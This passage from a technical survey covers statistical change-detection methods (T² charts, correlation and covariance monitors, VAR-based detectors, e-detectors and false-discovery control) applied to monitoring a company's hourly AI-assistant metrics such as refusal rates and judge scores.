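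Serial correlation makes the reference period less informative. With a carry-over of 0.5, 720 hours give about as much information about covariances as 430 independent hours. Near-duplicate metrics also cause trouble, because the difference between them has almost no variance. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) tested outlier detectors on highly collinear server metrics. On one machine, the false-positive rate worsened sharply for the detector that used the ordinary covariance estimate, even though the data for that estimate contained no outliers. It therefore makes sense to remove near-duplicates before estimating anything.

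Shrinkage pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. For example, the company could use 70% of the estimated matrix plus 30% of the identity matrix. The smallest variance in the 100-hour example then rises from 0.14 to about 0.4, and its weight in T² falls from about 7 to 2.5. However, T² no longer follows its textbook distribution. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T^2 in High Dimensions* (2025) describes deriving the new distribution as "delicate", even for a simple weighted average like this.

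*An Improvement on the Hotelling T^2 Test Using the Ledoit-Wolf Nonlinear Shrinkage* (2022) adjusts each eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separately. In simulations where some combinations of variables varied about 100 times as much as others, its test outperformed the classical one, while two tests that avoid inverting the covariance matrix did no better than chance. The paper supports its claim of a constant false-alarm rate with an intuitive argument, not a full proof.

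A factor model reduces the number of unknowns instead. Wu and Wu describe one in which every metric responds to a shared factor aₜ with its own loading γₖ, plus independent noise of variance σ². If the squared loadings add up to 1 and the factor's variance is θσ², then

Σ = σ²(I + θγγᵀ) and Σ⁻¹ = (1/σ²)(I − (θ/(1 + θ))γγᵀ).

For 40 metrics, this model has 41 unknowns instead of 820, and its covariance matrix can always be inverted. But a single factor is unlikely to be enough for the company, because its judge scores share a judge, while most of its log metrics depend on the mix of clients. Any dependence the model leaves out stays in the whitened values and can inflate their sum again.

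### Hotelling charts on serially correlated data

Vanhatalo and Kulahci studied what happens when metrics are correlated both with one another and over time. Each metric followed an autoregressive model, and the chart used 500 reference observations and a limit meant to give an ARL of 370. They compared the ordinary covariance estimate with one calculated from differences between successive observations, which some textbooks recommend. They also tried charting the prediction errors of the true time-series model. For five metrics, the ARLs were:

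| Carry-over φ | Raw data, ordinary covariance | Raw data, successive differences | Prediction errors, ordinary covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 380 | 46 | 369 |
| 0.5 | 349 | 10 | 382 |
| 0.95 | 202 | 1 | 393 |

The ordinary estimate works well at moderate carry-over because a T² chart, like a Shewhart chart, tests each hour separately and does not accumulate evidence. The drop to 202 at φ = 0.95 is probably due to estimation error, since 500 such observations give only about as much information about covariances as 26 independent ones. As with a single metric, using successive differences makes the estimate too small. At φ = 0.5 this doubles T², which is enough to explain an ARL of 10.

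Prediction errors gave the steadiest ARL but not always the fastest detection. When one of the five metrics shifted by one standard deviation and φ was 0.5, the chart of prediction errors took 111 observations to detect the shift and the raw chart took 32. With φ = 0.95, the chart of prediction errors took 13 and the raw chart took 56, because the first prediction error after the shift is then very large. These figures overstate how well prediction errors would work in practice, because Vanhatalo and Kulahci used the true model rather than an estimated one. For 40 metrics, even a first-order model that lets every metric depend on every other has 1,600 carry-over coefficients to estimate.

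### When only the correlations change

The correlations can change while every mean stays the same. For example, refusals and error flags might be unrelated until an update lets one failing tool trigger both. If both hourly rates keep their old means and variances, separate charts of the two rates may show nothing unusual.

T² detects some changes in correlation but not others. If two metrics with a baseline correlation of 0.8 become independent, the average of T² rises from 2 to 5.6. If two independent metrics become correlated, the average stays at 2, and only its spread increases.

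Gao, Xie and Li (2025), in *Online Window-Limited Change Detection in Correlation Structure*, monitor the correlations directly. Their method estimates a baseline correlation matrix from H reference observations. At each new observation, it then does the following:

1. For every possible starting time in a recent window, it estimates the correlation matrix of the n observations since then.
2. It subtracts the baseline correlation of each pair of metrics and squares the difference.
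3. It multiplies each square by nH/(n + H), so that it averages about 1 when nothing has changed.
4. It adds up the results, to detect changes in many pairs, or takes the largest, to detect changes in a few.
5. It raises an alarm if the highest value over all starting times reaches the threshold.

Running the sum and the maximum together worked well for both kinds of change. In simulations with 50 initially uncorrelated metrics, the sum took up to 47.2 observations to detect a rise to 0.5 in every correlation, and up to 75.6 when only a quarter of the pairs changed. The paper approximates the delay by dividing the threshold by the sum of the squared changes. This gives fewer than 5 observations for the first case, so the approximation is a poor guide here.

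For 50 independent metrics and a window of 20, the threshold formula is slightly conservative for the sum but sets the threshold too low for the maximum. It gives 17.6 for an ARL of 50,000, but Gao and colleagues needed 17.9 in simulation for an ARL of 10,000. An operator who relied on the formula for the maximum would get false alarms more than five times as often as intended.

Serial correlation is a bigger problem because the formula assumes independence over time. With 50 metrics there are 1,225 pairs, so the sum averages about 1,225 in the baseline. The simulated threshold for an ARL of 10,000 is 1,338. If every metric has a carry-over of 0.5, the estimated correlations become noisier and the average rises to nearly 2,000. That is above the threshold, so the monitor would raise a false alarm almost as soon as its window filled.

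Gao and colleagues also propose setting the threshold from data by repeatedly picking metrics at random, reversing the sign of their whole series and recalculating the statistic. This keeps the hours in order and so preserves the serial correlation. However, the published algorithm appears to compare the reversed data with the original baseline matrix. If two judge scores have a correlation of 0.9, reversing one changes the correlation to −0.9. This registers as an enormous change and pushes the threshold far too high. The procedure therefore seems better suited to metrics that are nearly uncorrelated in the baseline.

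Other methods monitor the whole covariance matrix. *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (2026) compares recent and reference covariance matrices through the eigenvalues of their ratio. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) develops four statistics that respond differently to different kinds of change, and sets their thresholds with a bootstrap. The covariance matrix also changes when only the variances of the metrics change. The company's refusal rate is noisier at night, when there are fewer requests. A covariance monitor could therefore raise an alarm every night unless the operator first rescales the metrics for traffic volume.

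## Procedures proved for series correlated over time and across metrics

A few procedures have proofs that cover many metrics correlated both over time and with one another. The proofs assume weak dependence, meaning that the effect of any one event fades fast enough for long sums to behave like sums of independent values, but with the long-run variance in place of the ordinary variance. Most of the guarantees hold only in the limit of long reference periods or many metrics. The company has 40 metrics and, after four weeks, 672 hourly values of each.

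### Weak dependence in plain terms

Suppose two copies of the customer assistant go through the same random events, except that in one hour they get different users. If dependence is weak, the two records soon become almost identical again. Gösmann and colleagues require the typical difference t hours later to be at most a constant times βᵗ, for some β below 1. In the AR(1) model the difference is proportional to φᵗ, so with φ = 0.5 only 0.1% of it is left after ten hours. If a large client changes the traffic for three weeks, the condition may still hold with a β very close to 1, but the limit is then a good approximation only for reference periods much longer than three weeks.

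Some proofs assume M-dependence, a stricter condition under which values more than M hours apart are independent. An AR(1) series satisfies this only approximately.

Dependence between metrics has to be weak as well. Gösmann and colleagues require the long-run correlation between metrics to be bounded away from 1 and to approach zero for metrics that are far apart in some ordering. Long-run correlation is the correlation between sums of two metrics over a long period, so it includes lagged effects, such as complaints that follow error flags. The condition allows a block of ten judge scores with correlation 0.9 if such blocks stay small as the number of metrics grows, but it rules out a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of metrics.

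### A running average for each metric

The procedure of Gösmann and colleagues takes m reference values of each metric and then monitors for at most Tm further hours. At hour k of monitoring, it considers every possible change-point since monitoring began. For a change after j hours, it compares the mean of the latest k − j values with the mean of everything earlier, including the reference period:

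Eₖ = max over j < k of (k − j)/(√m σ̂) × |mean after the split − mean before it|.

Here σ̂² estimates the metric's long-run variance using only the reference period, so a later change cannot distort the estimate. The alarm goes off when Eₖ/(1 + k/m) exceeds a threshold c for any metric.

Multiplying out the means simplifies this rule. Let Aₙ be the average of a metric's first n values, counted from the start of the reference period. The alarm goes off when two of these running averages, both taken after the reference period ended, differ by more than cσ̂/√m. The monitor needs to store only the current average and the highest and lowest averages so far. In this form the method needs very little computation, although Gösmann and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding.

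For weakly dependent data, the scaled path of running averages approaches a Wiener process that runs for a time q = T/(T + 1). The statistic for one metric therefore approaches the range of that process, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. The main mathematical result is that the largest of d such ranges, suitably scaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maxima. This gives the threshold

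c = √(q/(2 log d)) × (2 log d + ½ log(16/(π log d)) + g),

where g is 2.97 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. With 40 metrics and four weeks of monitoring (T = 1), c is 2.74. The 5% covers the whole monitoring period and holds only in the limit, as m and d grow.

With as few as 40 metrics, this formula is conservative. If the metrics are independent of one another, the exact distribution of the range gives a threshold of 2.54, and the formula's threshold of 2.74 gives a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. Correlation between metrics makes the alarm more conservative still, as with the union bound. If the metrics are normally distributed and their long-run variances are known, this follows from the Gaussian correlation inequality. The requirement that long-run correlations fade therefore matters less in practice than the requirement on serial correlation.

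The procedure can also identify the metrics that changed. After an alarm, the operator removes the metrics that caused it and continues with the rest. Gösmann and colleagues prove that the chance of ever removing an unchanged metric is asymptotically at most 5%, and that the procedure finds every change that is large enough and not too close to the end of monitoring.

### Error rates with small reference samples

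Gösmann and colleagues simulated four kinds of data without a change, 1,000 times each. The table shows the share of runs with a false alarm when there are 200 metrics, the target rate is 5%, and monitoring lasts as long as the reference period. The first figure in each cell uses the threshold formula, and the second uses a bootstrap threshold from simulated normal data.

| Data | 100 reference values | 200 reference values | 500 reference values |
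|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, skewed | 13.7% / 13.1% | 6.7% / 7.3% | 4.5% / 9.8% |
| AR(1) with φ = 0.1 | 11.3% / 11.1% | 8.0% / 8.1% | 4.1% / 8.1% |
| Moving average, heavy tails | 7.6% / 7.5% | 4.2% / 4.2% | 3.6% / 6.4% |
| Correlated between metrics only | 7.3% / 7.0% | 4.1% / 4.1% | 2.8% / 6.4% |

The highest rate in the study was 16.6%, for the skewed data with 100 reference values and a monitoring period four times as long. The bootstrap did not help much here, and with 500 reference values it did worse than the formula. However, all the bootstrap figures in a column share one simulated threshold, so an error in that threshold would affect them all. To save time, the thresholds were also simulated as if the metrics were independent, so the study does not test how well the bootstrap works with estimated correlations.

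These simulations cover only mild correlation between neighbouring values (the strongest, in the moving-average model, is about 0.25), and no model combines serial correlation with correlation between metrics. A mean estimated from 672 hours with φ = 0.5 is about as precise as one estimated from 224 independent hours, so the closest column is the one with 200 reference values, where the rates of 4% to 8% would be tolerable.

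The method's weak point is its estimate of the long-run variance. The estimator's bandwidth determines how many lagged covariances it includes. In their simulations, Gösmann and colleagues set the bandwidth to log₁₀ m, which is 2.8 for 672 hours. If φ is 0.5, the published formula then gives an average estimate of about 2.1, when the true value is 3. With 40 metrics of this kind, the chance of a false alarm in four weeks would be about 20% with the threshold formula and 40% with the exact threshold. A bandwidth of 10 reduces the bias to 6% but makes the estimate noisier, and the chance of a false alarm with the threshold formula falls to about 6%. The company therefore needs a much larger bandwidth than the one in the study to get close to the promised 5%.

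The procedure is also slow. With φ = 0.5, the running average has to move by 0.18 standard deviations to raise an alarm, and it moves slowly because it includes the whole reference period. A shift of one standard deviation at the start of monitoring takes about 150 hours to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 16 days. By the generalised Siegmund formula, forty CUSUMs with thresholds raised for the same correlation would detect the larger shift in about 60 hours, with a similar chance of a false alarm per month. That comparison favours the CUSUMs, because it assumes that the operator knows the baseline and the long-run variance exactly. In the study itself, with 100 metrics, 100 reference values and 50 observations after the change, the procedure detected a shift of 0.7 standard deviations in a single metric in about a quarter of runs.

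Gösmann and colleagues also applied the procedure to 105 years of daily flows in a German river, treating each day of the year as a metric and the first 35 years as the reference period. At the 5% level, it flagged 33 of the 365 days. They attribute the alarm for 10 July to a single flood in 1954, so one anomaly can trigger an alarm if the reference period is short. With 672 reference hours, a single hour would have to be about 71 long-run standard deviations from the mean to trigger one.

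### Changes in how metrics affect one another

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts every metric from recent values of all the metrics. With one lag, it has the form

Xₜ = A Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Xₜ contains the 40 metrics, εₜ contains the forecast errors, and the entry of A in row i and column j is the effect of metric j on metric i an hour later. Tian and Safikhani (2024), in *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models*, developed a monitor for changes in A:

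1. Estimate A from the reference period by penalised least squares, which sets most of its entries to zero.
2. Every hour, average the squared forecast errors over all metrics and the last ω hours.
3. Subtract the average from the reference period and divide by the standard error.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is beyond the normal quantile for an hourly false-alarm probability of α. For α = 1/1,000, the limits are ±3.29.

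They prove that the standardised result approaches a standard normal distribution as the reference period grows. The proof requires most entries of A to be zero. It also requires the forecast errors to have light tails, to be independent over time, and to be uncorrelated across metrics. The metrics themselves may still be correlated, because they influence one another through A.

Tian and Safikhani expect an ARL of at least 1/α when the reference period is long enough, but their theorem covers only one hour at a time. Adding up the hourly false-alarm probabilities guarantees an ARL of only about 1/(2α), as it does for p-values that are each valid on their own. The true ARL is probably longer than this minimum, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and false alarms cluster.

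In simulations with 10 to 100 metrics and 500 to 2,000 reference values, run lengths mostly exceeded the target when the reference period was long and fell below it when the period was too short. More metrics required more data. Tian and Safikhani recommend a window of 10 log(p²) hours for p metrics and one lag, and a reference period 10 to 15 times as long. For 40 metrics, the window is 74 hours and the reference period is 740 to 1,110 hours, so 672 hours is slightly too short.

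The main danger of a short reference period is overfitting. Fitting coefficients makes errors in the reference period slightly too small and later errors slightly too large. With q nonzero coefficients per metric, the gap averages about 2q/672 of the error variance, which shifts the monitor's statistic by about 0.11q standard deviations. The hourly chance of a false alarm rises from 0.1% to about 0.17% with three coefficients per metric, and to 1.6% with ten.

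Correlated forecast errors are a more serious problem for the company. Suppose the errors of the ten judge scores have pairwise correlation 0.9 and all other errors are independent. The squared errors of the judge scores rise and fall together, which raises the statistic's standard deviation from 1 to 1.7. The hourly chance of a false alarm rises to about 5%, which would mean more than one false alarm a day if the hours were independent. Tian and Safikhani leave correlated errors to future work.

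This monitor is also poor at detecting a rise in the refusal rate. If φ is 0.5 and one of the 40 metrics shifts by one standard deviation, the statistic moves by only 0.3 standard deviations, because the forecasts adapt to the new level and averaging dilutes what remains of the shift. The monitor is suited to detecting changes in the dynamics, such as when users start to retry more often after a refusal.

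Tian and Safikhani compared their monitor with ocd, the mixture statistic, Mei's sum and other methods on five metrics. When 80% of each metric's value carried over to the next time step, the other methods raised false alarms more often than they had on independent data. In a second test on 186 American stocks, the monitor's alarms formed 13 clusters between 2005 and 2015, and they matched each cluster with a news event. That evidence is weak, since almost every date has some economic news. The reference period was also only 200 days, while the paper's advice for 186 series implies a window of about 105 days and at least 1,000 days of reference data.

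### Changes in the covariance matrix

*Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (Li and Li, 2019) presents a method that monitors the covariance matrix and assumes M-dependence. For two independent observations with the baseline mean subtracted, the squared inner product is larger on average when their covariance matrices are similar. At each possible change-point within a window of the last H observations, the method compares the squared inner products of pairs on the same side with those of pairs on opposite sides, and adds up the differences. It leaves out pairs that are M or fewer steps apart, because serial correlation would inflate their products. The total then averages zero when there is no change.

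The operator estimates M from the reference period. For each lag, the method adds up the squared covariances between all pairs of metrics. The estimate of M is one less than the first lag where this sum is at most 5% of the sum at lag zero. In simulations, the estimate was right in 99 of 100 runs when the true M was 0, and in 96 of 100 when it was 1.

An explicit formula gives the ARL as a function of the threshold and H. It holds in the limit as the number of metrics, the window and the threshold grow. With H = 100, for example, a threshold of 3.58 standard deviations should give an ARL of 5,038. Li and Li tested the formula with 200 reference observations and data that were strongly correlated over time and across metrics. In the model with M = 2, the correlation was 0.49 between neighbouring observations and 0.88 between neighbouring metrics.

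| Metrics | Window | Target ARL | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 5,038 | 5,118 | 4,527 | 4,253 |
| 200 | 150 | 5,118 | 5,120 | 5,097 | 5,280 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,038 | 6,570 | 6,102 | 5,878 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 5,118 | 6,162 | 6,586 | 6,794 |

The worst shortfall is 16%, which is very good for correlated data, but it comes from data that are exactly M-dependent, and AR(1) data are not. If all 40 metrics have φ = 0.5, the 5% rule gives M = 2, but values three hours apart still have a correlation of 0.125. Each inner product adds up this correlation over all 40 metrics. If the metrics are independent of each other, the leftover correlation raises the statistic's mean by nearly one standard deviation, which is enough to shorten the ARL considerably. The effect grows with the number of metrics. Setting M to 5 by hand would remove almost all of it.

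The theory also requires that no single combination of metrics dominates the variance. Li and Li note that this condition fails when all pairs of metrics have the same correlation. Specifically, the ratio tr(Σ⁴)/(tr Σ²)² must approach zero, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For 40 metrics, the ratio is 0.025 if they are independent and 0.8 if every pair has correlation 0.3, so the ARL formula may be unreliable for metrics that all depend on the same traffic.

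Once the window contains only new data, the two sides of every split look alike again, so a change also has to be large enough to trigger the alarm before then. By Li and Li's approximation, with H = 100, the covariance matrix must change by about 19%, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the company's metrics are independent and two of them develop a correlation of 0.8, the change is slightly too small. A rise of 0.2 in every correlation among the ten judge scores is large enough.

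### A lifetime bound with an unknown constant

The remaining proof for serially correlated data is of a different kind, because it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Chen, Okhrin and Wang (2021), in *Monitoring network changes in social media*, convert the network at each time into a vector, which contains either the strength of every link or the total strength of each node's links. The vector could just as well contain 40 metrics. At each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

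1. For every metric and every past split, it calculates the standardised difference between the means before and after the split.
2. It sets differences below a threshold λₜ to zero and shrinks the others by λₜ.
3. It finds the combination of metrics that best summarises the remaining differences. This is an estimate of the direction of the change. If no differences remain, it picks a direction at random.
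4. It raises an alarm when several successive directions are close to one another.

Before a change, successive random directions in 40 dimensions are unlikely to be close. The threshold λₜ = 2√log(t²p/α) keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α if the data are normal and independent over time, whatever the correlation between metrics. The guarantee is exact but requires knowing the metrics' variances.

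For serially correlated data, the theorem assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of independent past shocks, and the threshold becomes

λₜ = KBC √log(t³p/α).

C limits the tails of the shocks and B limits the sum of the weights. For a standardised AR(1) metric, B is the square root of the long-run variance, so the threshold rises as it does in corrections for a single metric. But the theorem doesn't give a value for the constant K, so it proves that a suitable threshold exists without providing a way to calculate it. The weights must also be the same for all metrics, so the refusal rate and the response time would need identical patterns of serial correlation.

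The proven limit on the delay has little practical use either. Even for independent data, the theorem would cover a change of one standard deviation in one of 40 metrics only if it came after about five million hours without a change. The constants in such proofs are usually far too large, so the real delay may be reasonable. But the company's guarantee would depend on a threshold chosen by simulation.

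### An adaptive method that needs independent hours

The method of Wu and colleagues, which combines squared and sixth powers of the differences in means, allows weak correlation between metrics but assumes independence over time. Their simulations used 100 reference values of 50 metrics and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The correlation between neighbouring metrics ranged from 0 to 0.8, and correlation decreased with distance. The combined method's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 9%, but the version using only squared differences reached 14.5% at the highest correlation.

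Methods with thresholds set for independent metrics did much worse. At a correlation of 0.8, the false-alarm rate of the SUM-shrinkage scheme by Liu and colleagues rose from 10.5% to 40.9%. The rate for Mei's sum fell from 9.4% to zero, which is surprising for a sum of positively correlated metrics.

The squared version multiplies values from different hours and relies on these products averaging zero, so serial correlation affects it strongly. Suppose the company monitors for as long as its reference period, and its 40 metrics are independent of one another. With φ = 0.1, the average of the statistic for a change at the start of monitoring is about one standard deviation too high. With φ = 0.5, it is about nine standard deviations too high, relative to the standard deviation under independence, so a false alarm is almost certain. Wu and colleagues leave weak dependence over time to future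 work. Until that work is done, the company could use the method only on prediction errors or other nearly independent observations.

### Comparison

Three of the five procedures detect shifts in the mean. Of these three, only the one by Gösmann and colleagues has a threshold that the company can calculate for serially correlated metrics.

| Procedure | Type of change | Dependence allowed | Reference data | False-alarm guarantee | Computing cost |
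|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gösmann and colleagues | Mean of any metric | Fades geometrically over time; weak between most metrics | 100 to 500 values in simulations | Probability over a fixed period, asymptotic | Very low with running averages |
| Tian and Safikhani | Effects of metrics on one another | Sparse VAR with errors uncorrelated between metrics | 740 to 1,110 hours for 40 metrics | Normal limit for each hour; ARL checked by simulation | One model fit, then very low |
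| Li and Li | Covariance matrix | None beyond M steps; no dominant combination of metrics | 200 values in simulations | ARL, asymptotic | Moderate; compares pairs within a window |
| Chen, Okhrin and Wang | Mean of a few metrics | The same linear pattern over time for all metrics; any correlation between metrics | No separate period, but known variances | Lifetime probability, with an unspecified constant | Grows with time, because it rechecks all past splits |
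| Wu and colleagues | Mean of few or many metrics | None over time; weak between metrics | 100 values in the main simulations | Probability over a fixed period, asymptotic | Grows with time, but a recursion makes it about 13 times faster |

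## E-detectors: guarantees that do not assume independence

The asymptotic procedures must estimate how strongly the metrics depend on their past, and their error rates are reliable only after a long reference period. E-detectors do not need that estimate. They keep the classical proof of the ARL bound, which depends on the data only through condition (★), but replace the likelihood ratio with a quantity that satisfies a weaker version of (★). The bound holds exactly at any sample size. However, the operator needs a limit on how each metric behaves before a change, and detection is slower.

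### From likelihood ratios to evidence factors

An evidence factor is a nonnegative number Lₜ that the monitor computes from each new observation. Before a change, its expected value given the history must be at most one:

E∞[Lₜ | history up to t − 1] ≤ 1.

A likelihood ratio with the correct conditional densities is an evidence factor, but others need no density at all. Suppose a score Xₜ always lies between 0 and 1, like a refusal flag or a rescaled judge score, and its expected value given the history never exceeds a ceiling m. Then

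Lₜ = 1 + λ(Xₜ/m − 1)

is an evidence factor for any λ between 0 and 1. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* builds its monitor from factors of this kind, which have a simple reading as bets. A gambler spends a share λ of their money on tickets that cost m each and pay out Xₜ, and keeps the rest. If a ticket is never worth more than m on average, the gambler cannot expect to gain, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

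*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) replaces the likelihood ratios in the two classical recursions with evidence factors. The resulting Shiryaev–Roberts statistic Rₜ and CUSUM statistic Vₜ are both e-detectors, which are nonnegative running statistics M that start at zero and satisfy E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T] for every stopping time T. Rₜ satisfies this bound because its expected increase is at most one per observation, and Vₜ does because it is never larger than Rₜ.

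If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, the ARL is at least 1/α. As in the classical proof, M is at least 1/α at the alarm time T, so 1/α ≤ E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T].

With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts always raises its alarm at least as early as CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it unless the operator knows the baseline well enough to lower CUSUM's threshold, which can be much higher than necessary. In the extreme case where every factor equals 1, Rₜ increases from 1 in steps of 1 until it reaches 1/α, while Vₜ stays at 1 forever.

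The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, however strongly they depend on one another. The company can therefore average the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics of its 40 metrics and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. This guarantee holds even when the metrics are correlated, whereas correlation can invalidate the guarantee for a sum of log-scale CUSUMs. However, the largest statistic usually dominates the average, so the rule behaves much like the maximum rule and is slow to detect a small shift across all metrics.

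An e-detector also limits early false alarms. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that the chance of a false alarm by a stopping time σ is at most α times σ's expected value. Unlike the earlier limits for fixed periods, this bound also covers periods whose end depends on the data. For example, the company might monitor until its next model release and bring the release forward when complaints rise. Conversely, every alarm rule that satisfies the bound for all such periods comes from some e-detector. Rules that satisfy only the ARL bound correspond to "weak" e-detectors, whose averages need not be valid.

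The same result holds when the false-alarm budget is based on something other than time. If the judge grades more answers on some days than on others, the company can limit false alarms per graded answer instead of per hour.

### Which dependence is allowed

The proof allows any dependence over time and between metrics, as long as each factor's expected value given the history of all the metrics is at most one. The distribution of the observations can change every hour, and their variance can depend on the past. For the betting factor above, the only requirement on the dependence is that the conditional mean stays at or below the ceiling.

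Ordinary serial correlation in the mean can break this requirement. For example, suppose a product's refusal flag is 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 otherwise. Before any change, the chance of a refusal given the history varies between 2% and 4%, perhaps because different clients are active at different times. The operator wants to detect a rise to 10%.

Suppose the operator assumes a baseline refusal rate of 2%. The best bet for detecting a rate of 10% is λ = 0.082, which gives a factor of 5 for a refusal and 0.918 for any other answer. When the conditional refusal rate is 2%, the expected factor is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. When it is 4%, the expected factor is about 1.08, and the expected product over 100 requests is about 2,600 instead of 1, so the guarantee fails.

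If the rate stays at 4%, a CUSUM with these factors and a threshold of 100,000 has an ARL of roughly 5,000 requests, and Shiryaev–Roberts raises its alarm no later. At 2,000 requests an hour, both give a false alarm within about two and a half hours on average, whereas the guarantee would have been 50 hours.

Choosing the factors for a ceiling of 4% avoids the problem. The best bet is then λ = 0.0625, and the factors are 2.5 for a refusal and 0.9375 otherwise. Their expected value is 1 when the refusal rate is 4% and 0.97 when it is 2%. The ARL is therefore at least 100,000 requests, no matter how the rate moves within its range.

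The drawback is a longer delay. After the refusal rate rises to 10%, the average log factor is 0.034 per request instead of 0.084. Since log 100,000 is 11.5, detection takes about 340 requests instead of about 140, or ten minutes instead of four. For a flag, the average log factor depends only on the average refusal rate, so clustered refusals after the change make the delay more variable but barely change this estimate.

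The detection delay depends heavily on how far the new rate exceeds the ceiling. The table gives delays in requests for an ARL of 100,000, calculated as log(ARL) divided by the average log factor, with the best bet in each case.

| Ceiling | Rise to 5% | Rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 710 | 140 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 220 |
| 4% | 9,500 | 340 |
| 6% | Not reliably detected | 960 |

A ceiling of 4% also prevents the monitor from detecting a lasting rise from 2% to 4%. The operator can recover some sensitivity by varying the ceiling. If the rate normally reaches 4% only in the afternoon, the monitor can use a ceiling of 4% then and 2% at night. The factors remain valid because the operator fixes each ceiling before the observation arrives.

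For some metrics, no constant ceiling on the conditional mean is safe. For example, if a normally distributed hourly metric carries half of each deviation from its baseline mean into the next hour, its conditional mean has no upper limit. To keep the chance that the conditional mean exceeds the ceiling within 30 days to 1%, the ceiling would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations above the baseline mean. A smaller lasting rise might then never cause an alarm. A CUSUM on prediction errors can detect much smaller shifts, but it depends on a correct time-series model.

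A busy log also helps an e-detector with a ceiling. In the earlier retry example, if only one person is using the system, the next request after a refusal is a retry half the time, so its chance of refusal is about 33%. In a busy log, retries mix with thousands of other requests, so the conditional rate stays close to the overall 6.9%. However, this mixing does not reduce the long-run variance that harms an ordinary CUSUM.

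### Own history and joint history

A factor that is valid given its own metric's history can be invalid given the history of all the metrics. In an extreme example from Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the values of metric A are independent and standard normal, and metric B always equals the next value of metric A. Metric A's own history does not help predict its next value, but anyone who also sees metric B knows that value exactly.

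Suppose the monitor runs Shiryaev–Roberts on metric A with the factors exp(0.5Xₜ − 0.125). After the first hour, an operator looks at metric B, stops if it shows that A's next value will be negative, and otherwise waits one more hour. The expected stopping time is 1.5 hours. The cases that stop after one hour contribute 0.5 to the expected statistic and the others contribute 2 × 0.69, for a total of 1.88. This exceeds the expected stopping time, so the statistic is not an e-detector for an operator who uses both metrics.

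An alarm that uses only metric A is still valid, because metric B does not affect its timing. The problem arises when other metrics affect when the operator stops or what they report. For example, an alarm on error flags might prompt an engineer to check the refusal statistic when refusals are likely to be high.

A metric's ceiling in a joint alarm therefore has to hold given the past values of all the metrics. Suppose the refusal rate never exceeds 4% given past refusals alone, but reaches 7% after a burst of error flags. The ceiling has to be 7%, at least after such bursts. If the operator uses 7% all the time, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 1,900 requests, compared with about 340 under a 4% ceiling.

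Correlation between metrics within the same hour is harmless because the conditioning uses only earlier hours. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's example with normally distributed metrics, if a metric's conditional mean is at most zero before a change and its conditional variance is 1, then exp(λXₜ − λ²/2) is an evidence factor for any nonnegative λ chosen in advance. The operator does not need to know the 780 correlations between the 40 metrics. Lagged correlations still matter because they can push the conditional mean above zero.

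### Reporting which metrics have changed

An operator usually wants to know which metrics have changed as well as when to raise an alarm. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported metrics that have not changed, counted as zero if the report is empty. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that a monitor with a finite ARL cannot keep the FDR below 100% at every stopping time. Even if nothing ever changes, such a monitor eventually reports some metrics, and all of them are false discoveries. Stopping at that first report therefore gives an FDR of 100%, however late it comes.

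They propose to limit the error relative to the time spent waiting. Error over patience is the largest value of

FDR at T / E[T]

over all change-points and all stopping times T with a finite expected value. If it is at most α, the FDR is at most αB for any stopping rule that lasts B hours or less on average. To keep the FDR to 5% over 30 days, the company would choose α = 0.05/720, or 1/14,400. The ARL is then at least 14,400 hours.

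Their rule, e-d-BH, adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg method for testing many hypotheses. With 40 metrics, it works as follows:

1. Update one e-detector for each metric.
2. Sort the 40 values from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th value is at least 40/(αr).
4. Report the r metrics with the largest values, or none if no r qualifies.

For the company, a single metric needs an e-detector value of 576,000, two metrics need 288,000 each, and ten need 57,600 each. If a new judge version lifts the e-detectors of all ten judge scores to 60,000, the rule reports all ten, even though none would qualify alone.

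When the rule reports r metrics, each has an e-detector value of at least 40/(αr). Each unchanged metric in the report adds 1/r to the false share, and 1/r is at most α/40 times that metric's e-detector value. Summing over the unchanged metrics and taking expected values gives an FDR of at most αE[T]. The proof does not require independence, but it does require every e-detector to be valid given the joint history.

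The usual Benjamini–Hochberg method, which works with p-values, has no such protection against dependence. Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, note that dependence can multiply its FDR by up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/J for J hypotheses. This maximum factor is about 4.3 for 40 metrics, and some joint distributions reach it. Certain kinds of positive dependence do not increase the FDR, but an operator would have to show that the metrics are dependent in one of these ways.

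The guarantee for e-d-BH covers only the current report. The rule can withdraw a metric when its evidence weakens, so a list of every metric it has ever reported may contain a larger share of errors.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe two stricter alternatives. Dividing each e-detector by the time elapsed limits the FDR at every fixed hour, but not at an hour chosen because a report has just appeared. To limit the FDR at every stopping time, the operator must give later starting times smaller weights. With one natural choice of weights, a change after ν hours adds log(ν(ν + 1)) to the required log evidence. With a 5% limit and 40 metrics, a single metric needs log evidence of log(40/0.05) = 6.7 before this addition. After a year of hourly data, the addition is 18 and the total is about 25. e-d-BH with a 30-day limit requires 13.3, so using these weights instead nearly doubles the delay.

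### The experiment with 100 metrics

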